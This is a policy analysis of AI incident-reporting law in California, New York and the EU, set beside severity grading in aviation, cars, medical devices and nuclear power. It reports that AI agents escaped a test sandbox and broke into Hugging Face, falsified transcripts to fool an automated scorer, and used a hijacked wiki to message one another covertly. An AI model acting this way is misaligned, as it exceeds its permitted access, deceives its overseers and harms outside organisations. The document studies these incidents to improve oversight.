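Money won't quickly solve the shortage of people. Within a few months in 2026, METR investigated OpenAI's incident, agreed to investigate Anthropic's, received a request from the UK's AI Security Institute to review a third incident, placed staff inside Anthropic and agreed to an assessment at OpenAI. If METR tends to overlook something, outside reviews of nearly every major incident could miss it. METR also holds secrets from several competing developers, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models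 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Investigators' dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to remove. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. But an assessor who wants to be invited back has a stake in the findings, even without a fee. METR could study the attack only because OpenAI let it in, whereas a federal investigation board with legal powers wouldn't need an invitation.

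## What AI incident laws require and how regulators applied them

METR needed OpenAI's permission to study the Hugging Face break-in. A law could remove the need for permission by giving a public body the right to see the records and overrule the developer. The EU laws in force in 2026 do some of this, and California's do very little. In both places, the developer decides first whether an incident meets the legal definition, and if it decides the incident doesn't, it has no duty to report it.

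### What developers have to report

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer |
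| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, under a framework similar to California's | 72 hours | Developer |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Developer |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The harms listed in the Act, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Developer |

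SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. But most of the law's reporting requirements apply only after someone has been hurt.

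California legislators scaled back the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

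The law also defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways. In the whistleblower section, as reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, the theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. In the reporting section, it counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An employee could therefore correctly call a theft a critical safety incident even though the company was right not to report it.

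Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The public can also report incidents, but according to the text published by the legal database CounselStack, the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Hugging Face, for example, could have reported its own break-in, but an outsider rarely has the evidence to show what a model was trying to do.

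New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, as FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* points out, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said that the 72 hours would run from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. On that reading, the deadline has the same weakness as the SEC's four-day rule for cyberattacks, because the clock doesn't start until the company makes that determination. California's SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026).

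Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report borderline cases.

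A cyberattack that steals data without damaging anything doesn't clearly fit any of the Act's four kinds of harm, but the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

### Why California said the break-in was not reportable

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local in a statement that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

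Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for three of the law's four categories.

| Category in SB 53 | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk | No, because the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
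| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The last category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", even if no harm results.

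SB 53's exclusion for evaluations looks narrower than an early KQED report, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, suggested. The report interpreted the exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but "this behavior" in the exclusion refers to deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym is a test of hacking. The exclusion applies if a model lies to its monitors in a test designed to see whether it will, but probably not if it lies to them during a hacking test.

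Agents falsified transcripts to fool an automated scorer, which is some evidence of such deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents subverted nothing because the scorer didn't exist. It could also reply that they rarely tried to deceive people. But the clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" monitoring, which suggests an attempt is enough.

It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material or whether to measure it in relative or absolute terms. Suppose a developer put the chance of its models causing a catastrophe in the coming year at 0.1% before an incident and 0.2% afterwards. Its estimate has doubled, but it has risen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

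The developer also chooses the baseline. A company that already thought its models were deceptive could say it learned nothing new from an incident, much as Anthropic said that its break-ins weren't a new kind of misalignment. A company that had confidently called its models safe would find this harder to say, so the clause may require less of developers with worse expectations. OpenAI had published no loss-of-control tier for GPT-5.6, one of the models in the break-in, so outsiders had no baseline for comparison.

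So the clause comes closest to a test of whether an incident is catastrophic-relevant, but it leaves that judgment to the company, which its own model may have deceived. The state can disagree only if it has the facts, and METR didn't publish its evidence about the falsified transcripts until 16 days after Snow spoke. The office's later statement, as Mission Local quotes it, concerns cybersecurity incidents in general and doesn't address deception.

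California's officials don't fit the cost model's description of a regulator that raises too many alarms. That may be because they were applying a definition that legislators had already narrowed, and nobody was likely to blame them for reading it literally. Deciding that a company had no duty to report an incident also doesn't mean the incident was routine. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the same break-in.

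State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The bill's text supports him fairly well. It would have required developers to report certain events within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These events included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of controls. But developers would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, so OpenAI's on-call staff could have made the same mistake in June under SB 1047.

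Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", which is only partly true of its reporting rules. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to take up any change to it themselves.

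### How the EU's rules applied to the same incident

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The case for reporting is strong under the code of practice because the agents' attack was a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have been 25 July. Under the Act alone, someone would have to argue that stealing credentials and private code was serious harm to property, or that it infringed people's data-protection rights.

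The law also may not cover every model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55 applies to a model once its provider has placed it on the market. OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the break-in. But GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If customers in the EU could use that preview, at least one of the models was arguably on the market. A future incident might involve only an internal model, in which case Article 55 might not apply.

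A broader objection is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the European press think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials think the exemption no longer applies once an escaping agent affects people outside the lab.

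The Commission's position makes practical sense, because a developer usually has fewer safeguards around a model before release than after, and an attack by an unreleased model does its victim just as much harm. The legal argument is weaker. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI hadn't planned for its agents to attack anyone. A court could easily decide that only legislators can close this gap.

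OpenAI's conduct after two other incidents suggests that the rules are unclear in practice. In one, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. After outside researchers discovered this, OpenAI called it misalignment and filed an incident report with the Commission. Nobody had shown measurable harm, so it isn't clear which deadline applied, and the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

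In the other case, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI had filed no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two incidents differently, but outsiders can't check that reason, and the law provides few criteria for judging it.

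### The AI Office's inquiry

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it gained the power to enforce these rules. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by late August.

In October it emerged that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That judgment concerned how much the companies had disclosed. The office hasn't ruled that OpenAI's incident report broke the law or that either company misclassified an incident.

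*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) says the Commission's requests to providers of the most advanced models cover security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission wants to know whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It also wanted more detail about the break-ins, including whether they affected organisations based in the EU.

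As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it may open formal investigations in December or January. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. One possible ground is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. In that case, the Commission could penalise the conduct that led to an incident without deciding whether the incident was legally "serious".

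The inquiry shows what a regulator can add and how slowly it may work. METR had to accept OpenAI's limits on its investigation, whereas the AI Office could send the companies more questions when it wasn't satisfied. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers. The office can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model and its source code. If the Act covers unreleased models, an investigator with those powers might have been able to run the main model from the Hugging Face attack, which METR could not do.

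But almost 20 weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the Commission hadn't decided whether to open a case. A body that slow can review a classification, punish a bad one and set a precedent for the next incident, but it can't make the first decision or help an engineer who has to decide on a Saturday whether to stop a test.

### A test of eight criteria on ten incidents

If legislators define incidents badly, laws could also fail to cover serious ones that a developer wants to report. Gomez and colleagues looked for such gaps by running ten real or alleged incidents through their escalation procedure.

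Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the procedure's scope. Help with making a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm has occurred. For other incidents, assessors ask whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether it is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses.

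Five of the ten incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The procedure worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. One discarded case involved OpenAI, which allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The procedure discarded it because AI hadn't caused the attack. This exclusion may be right for a definition of AI incidents, but it means a company's failure to escalate a warning can go unrecorded.

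Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in existing rules that lead to missed alarms:

- Rules often require confirmed harm, even for risks where the harm would come too late to act on. A developer might see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. In SB 53, they find, only the deception clause works without confirmed harm.
- Rules assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the image generator in the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. One image might look like a moderate harm, while millions together are severe.
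- Some thresholds are impractical to test. A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether it has infringed fundamental rights. SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude a lot of serious harm.
- Rules expect an event with a beginning and an end. They don't fit continuous harms, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users' mental health.

The evidence for these patterns comes partly from the laws themselves and partly from the ten cases. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and assessed them using their own procedure and judgment; they didn't assess them under SB 53 or the EU Act. Ten cases also can't show how often the patterns matter. The finding about confirmed harm is the most secure, because anyone can check it against the text of the law, and the Hugging Face break-in illustrated it a few months later.

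Assessing incidents separately may also matter for catastrophic-relevant incidents. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and July, and each was easier to explain away on its own. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, and regulators could copy this approach.

Under Gomez and colleagues' procedure, the break-in would probably have led to immediate escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the loss of control and report it. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers can see most of the early signs but have the least reason to report them.

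### What happened when a government decided first

On 12 June 2026, before any company had asked it to act, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the government's approach a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

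The episode shows that a government can act quickly and impose a large burden on a developer that disagrees. It is much weaker evidence that a government can classify incidents well. Export controls keep sensitive technology away from foreign users, and officials can apply them without publishing their evidence. To judge whether the withdrawal was a false alarm, outsiders need to know what officials feared, what evidence they had, and what changed during the 19 days before the models returned.

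A quick reversal doesn't show whether a suspension was justified. A government might reasonably suspend a model for three weeks while it investigates, much as Anthropic halted its own tests in July. But it might also suspend a model on weak evidence, or to pressure a company, and withdraw the order when the company complies or the politics change.

A political motive is hard to rule out here. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had a public dispute with the administration over military uses of its models and took the government to court. This history doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted in bad faith, but it does show that a regulator can have interests other than avoiding blame for a catastrophe, which is the only one the cost model includes. An official who wants to punish a company would raise false alarms about it and perhaps miss serious incidents at a friendlier company.

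Published reasons and a right of appeal would make this kind of abuse harder. But in November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing models before release.

### Reporting rules under design

Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in October that Anthropic's breaches had prompted a White House reporting mandate. Its effect will depend largely on how officials design it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would combine incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency power, and would override state law on some subjects.

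SB 53 allows federal incident reporting rules to substitute for California's. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and breaking it would also violate California law. Because California's standard is so narrow, a fairly weak federal rule might qualify.

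The most detailed list of improvements comes from GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September. It recommends that governments:

- require developers to report near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents;
- make it easier to identify whose agent did something;
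- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out legal protections for companies that report early and candidly;
- check that developers fix the causes and share what they learn.

The first two proposals would close the gap that kept the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53. The rule on data would have helped METR, whose first batches of transcripts were badly incomplete. Better identification would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days investigating an attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

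The proposal for independent investigations also requires somebody to decide which incidents are "sufficiently serious". If the regulator decides, it needs to hear about many incidents that will turn out to be routine.

### Too many reports and too few people

One objection to wider reporting is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle, since few of their staff can read an agent's logs. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

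If developers sent the office 1,000 near-miss reports a year and each took two days to review, the work would take 2,000 working days. That would occupy about nine people full-time, more than a fifth of a safety unit of 40. The office could manage that, but it could not manage 100,000 reports, and automated searches can easily produce that many. For example, the first pass of Anthropic's scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts.

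The number of reports depends mainly on what triggers them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harmful events and near misses as incidents, and note that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A trigger that covers anything that could have caused harm is too broad for a regulator to use, because almost any mistake by a capable agent might qualify. A developer worried about fines would report everything, and one that wanted to hide an incident could bury it among the other reports.

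A narrower trigger could rely on facts that staff don't have to weigh, such as a model entering an outside organisation's system without permission or an agent getting out of its test environment. The Hugging Face break-in, the Medicare case and Anthropic's break-ins would all have qualified, however severe the companies thought they were. The number of qualifying incidents would probably be manageable. Faisal reports that the Commission cited more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents at frontier labs in 2026, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. Better searching would increase these numbers, but is very unlikely to bring them to millions.

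This kind of trigger covers only the incidents its drafters anticipated. A model that stayed inside its test environment but showed an alarming new skill in biology would not set it off. Regulators would still need a broader category for incidents like that, and they would have to judge what belongs in it and occasionally check the cases developers left out.

Singer and colleagues argue that governments should rely on developers' technical knowledge while giving public bodies the means to verify what developers say. They accept that acting too early could entrench bad rules and that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks, so they see SB 53 largely as a way to produce evidence. They conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

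That last condition wasn't met in 2026. SB 53 can't produce much evidence about incidents if the year's best-known one falls outside it. Their approach also needs verifiers, and the report's list of contributors suggests there are few of them. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A regulator hiring from such a small field will often employ people who know the companies well, though these moves are no reason to doubt the report.

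### Secrecy

California keeps incident reports confidential by exempting them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services has to publish only an annual summary of anonymised and combined information, starting in January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

There are good reasons for some confidentiality. A report may describe a flaw that attackers could use or a victim that doesn't want publicity, and companies write more frankly if they don't expect their reports to be used against them in a lawsuit. GovAI's proposed protections for early reporting are based on the same idea. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from noticing if a company consistently classifies its incidents too mildly. If only a few developers file a few reports each year, a combined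 summary may reveal little more than the total number.

A regulator could promptly publish that a developer had reported an incident, which category the developer chose and whether officials agreed, but withhold the technical account until the developer had fixed the flaw. Investors, victims and other developers could then see disagreements about severity without learning how to repeat the attack. The law could limit legal protection to companies that reported on time, so that a company couldn't claim it after a journalist had found the incident.

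Staff in both the EU and California have another way to raise disagreements with their company's classification of an incident. The EU has set up a whistleblower tool, and SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from that protection, and it may not cover every on-call security engineer. An on-call engineer may be the only person who saw an alert before someone closed it.

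### California's plans for stronger powers

On 18 November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that go well beyond SB 53 (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also expand incident reporting. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

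Two recent state laws could supply some of the independent assessors. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If such organisations had been able to examine models during training, they might have seen OpenAI's message boards in May, before anyone had an incident to report. They would depend less on the developer's goodwill than METR did, provided that developers couldn't choose the most lenient assessor.

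The announcement doesn't specify what would count as a reportable incident, who would investigate it, or what evidence would justify a shutdown. The evidence standard is especially important after the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, because a state official could also act too early or for political reasons. If a shutdown order expired after a short period unless an independent panel renewed it, the state could still act within hours, and a false alarm would do less damage.

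The state would also have to find out about the emergency in time. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and the Hugging Face attack lasted about three days. Even with the authority to stop a model, California officials could learn about an incident only after it was over, unless the state requires a much faster first notice that doesn't wait for the developer to judge the severity.

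## Who judges severity in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cars

AI regulators have been judging incidents for less than a year, but older industries have graded failures by severity for decades. Official investigations into their worst mistakes often record who chose the grade and what they knew at the time. These industries divide the job of grading differently, so their records include mistakes by both regulators and manufacturers.

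### Boeing's rating of the 737 MAX software

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the airflow.

US aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Under the usual interpretation of the rules, a major failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. The KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, explains that this rating meant Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses, one of which could have exposed the danger of relying on a single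 sensor. A higher rating should also have ruled out the single-sensor design.

The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the warnings that a faulty sensor would also set off. On the flights that crashed, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

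The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the main decisions in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

| Date | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to a simulated failure and found it "catastrophic"; an engineer asked whether to raise the rating | Boeing engineers and test pilots |
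| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | A Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| March 2016 | Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6 | Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX general manager, and Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change |
| June 2016 | A review concluded that faulty sensor readings required no redesign | Boeing engineers and pilots |
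| March 2017 | The plane received its certificate | FAA |

Teal told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. His approval therefore did little to check the engineers' judgment. The committee also found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the pilot's response time.

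That result is slightly less damning than it looks, because the pilot was flying a tightening turn, for which Boeing's documents rated the failure as hazardous, one level above major. But the test came before Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful.

Investigators disagree about whether Boeing tested the stronger version properly. Boeing told the NTSB that its pilots had tried the failure at full strength in a simulator, but the KNKT found that no test had let the tail reach the 2.5-degree limit. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the KNKT's finding that Boeing considered only three seconds of movement, up to 0.81 degrees.

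The FAA could have corrected the rating, but it had little reason to examine MCAS. It relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the process didn't ensure that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough.

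On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Their report left out important details and arrived outside office hours, and the airline's duty manager did not recognise the flight as a serious incident, a classification that would have required an investigation. The same plane crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board.

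In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total killed in MAX crashes to 346.

### General Motors and "customer convenience"

In 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, the General Motors engineer in charge of a new ignition switch, approved it for production although it turned too easily to meet the company's specification. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the switch while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and could disable the front airbags.

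The program quality manager for the Chevrolet Cobalt had such a stall himself and considered it a matter of convenience, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. In 2004 and 2005, other engineers considered fixing the switch but decided it posed no safety concern and left it alone, citing cost among other reasons. GM sent dealers advice and rejected an improved key that would have cost less than a dollar per car, according to prosecutors in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015).

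GM had committees that should have caught the mistake. One included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that they could recognise when a problem in one part affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). But GM's engineers didn't realise that the airbags would not deploy once the switch had moved. They therefore saw the switch as a "customer convenience" problem (Valukas, quoted in GM Authority, 2014). An independent engineer who didn't know about the airbags might have agreed. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they treated agents' unauthorised communication as part of a hacking test.

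The label also affected whether cost was an acceptable reason not to fix a problem. Engineers may reasonably refuse to spend a dollar per car to remove an annoyance, but refusing to spend it to prevent deaths is much harder to defend.

GM's later conduct was worse. By the spring of 2012, some of its investigators, supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could disable airbags and that people had died in crashes where it might have done so. The law gave GM five days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months and kept its investigation outside the normal recall process. GM paid $900 million and, in an agreement attached to the U.S. Attorney's *Verified Complaint* (2015), admitted that it had failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect.

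GM acknowledged 15 deaths, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) puts the number at at least 124. The higher figure comes from claims accepted by GM's compensation fund, which required less proof of cause than a court would.

The car safety regulator missed the defect too. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags in the Cobalt had failed to open, but a panel decided against it. The regulator had legal powers but far less information than GM.

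The Boeing and GM cases can't show how often manufacturers misjudge severity, because they are famous for having ended badly. Both companies rated many other faults, and nobody has checked how many of those ratings were right. A manufacturer that got one rating in 10,000 wrong could cause the same kind of disaster as one that got one in 100 wrong.

### Late reports about medical devices

A US medical device manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably contribute to one if it happened again, so the law covers near misses.

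The manufacturer decides whether an event meets the test. But it must keep a file on each possible case, including any reasons for not reporting it, and FDA inspectors can read the file. An AI regulator with the same power could check the incidents that developers decided not to report.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date manufacturers said they had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. It covered about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

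| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that manufacturers failed to submit over 1.2 million reports on time, but that figure includes the reports with unusable dates. The researchers could show that about 600,000 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months.

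Manufacturers reported at least 14% of malfunctions late, compared with at least 7% of deaths, possibly because a death is harder to dismiss as routine. But reports on high-risk devices were late more often than those on low-risk devices (22.4% against 6.9%), so manufacturers weren't simply prioritising the most dangerous products.

More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical manufacturer behaves. There are so few frontier AI developers that one company's reporting habits could dominate the AI figures in the same way.

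Unlike the disasters at Boeing and GM, the study gives a rate, but only of late reporting. Its data omit events that manufacturers wrongly decided weren't reportable. Everhart and colleagues also couldn't determine why reports were late or whether the delays had harmed patients. An editorial published with the study recommends searching routine health records for harm instead of relying on manufacturers' reports. The AI equivalent would be to search developers' logs.

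### How the nuclear regulator grades a failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does the grading itself. It stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, so it doesn't have to wait for the operator to report a problem. Its "significance determination process" works roughly like this:

1. An inspector identifies something that the operator should have foreseen and prevented, and drops it if it is minor.
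2. The inspector answers a set of screening questions. If the answers show that the failure had very little effect on safety, the NRC grades it green.
3. Otherwise, a risk analyst estimates how much the failure increased the chance of damage to the reactor's core.
4. A panel of NRC staff reviews the analysis. If the preliminary grade is above green, the NRC sends the operator its reasoning.
5. The operator can reply in writing or argue its case at a conference, which is usually public.
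6. The NRC issues the final grade. The operator then has 30 days to appeal, but only on narrow grounds, such as the staff having departed from their own guidance.

| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | More than 100 in a million |

Suppose a broken pump raises the chance of core damage by 40 in a million for each year it stays broken. If it was broken for six months, the increase is 20 in a million, and the grade is yellow. If the operator can show that the pump worked until two months before the inspection, the increase falls to about 7 in a million, and the grade drops to white. The two sides can argue usefully because they both know the grade depends on how long the pump was broken.

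The severity grade largely determines how many extra inspections a nuclear plant will face, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't have to negotiate the consequences each time. But the operator supplies much of the information about the plant, and a disputed grade can take months to settle.

### How the NRC failed at Davis-Besse

In 2001, after inspections found dangerous cracks in the nozzles on top of one plant's reactor, the NRC asked operators of similar plants to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

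In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Nobody was hurt, but only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding back the high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy, and that it had in effect demanded proof of danger before acting. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections, and later agreed to pay $28 million. But two years before the discovery, the NRC's inspectors at the plant had access to a report with a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

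The NRC gave the corrosion its highest grade, red, in May 2003, more than a year after workers found the hole. Its staff could use the grading system to recognise a serious failure once the damage was visible, but in 2001 they had to judge from cracks at another plant and incomplete inspections. People who classify AI incidents will usually have to rely on similarly indirect and incomplete evidence.

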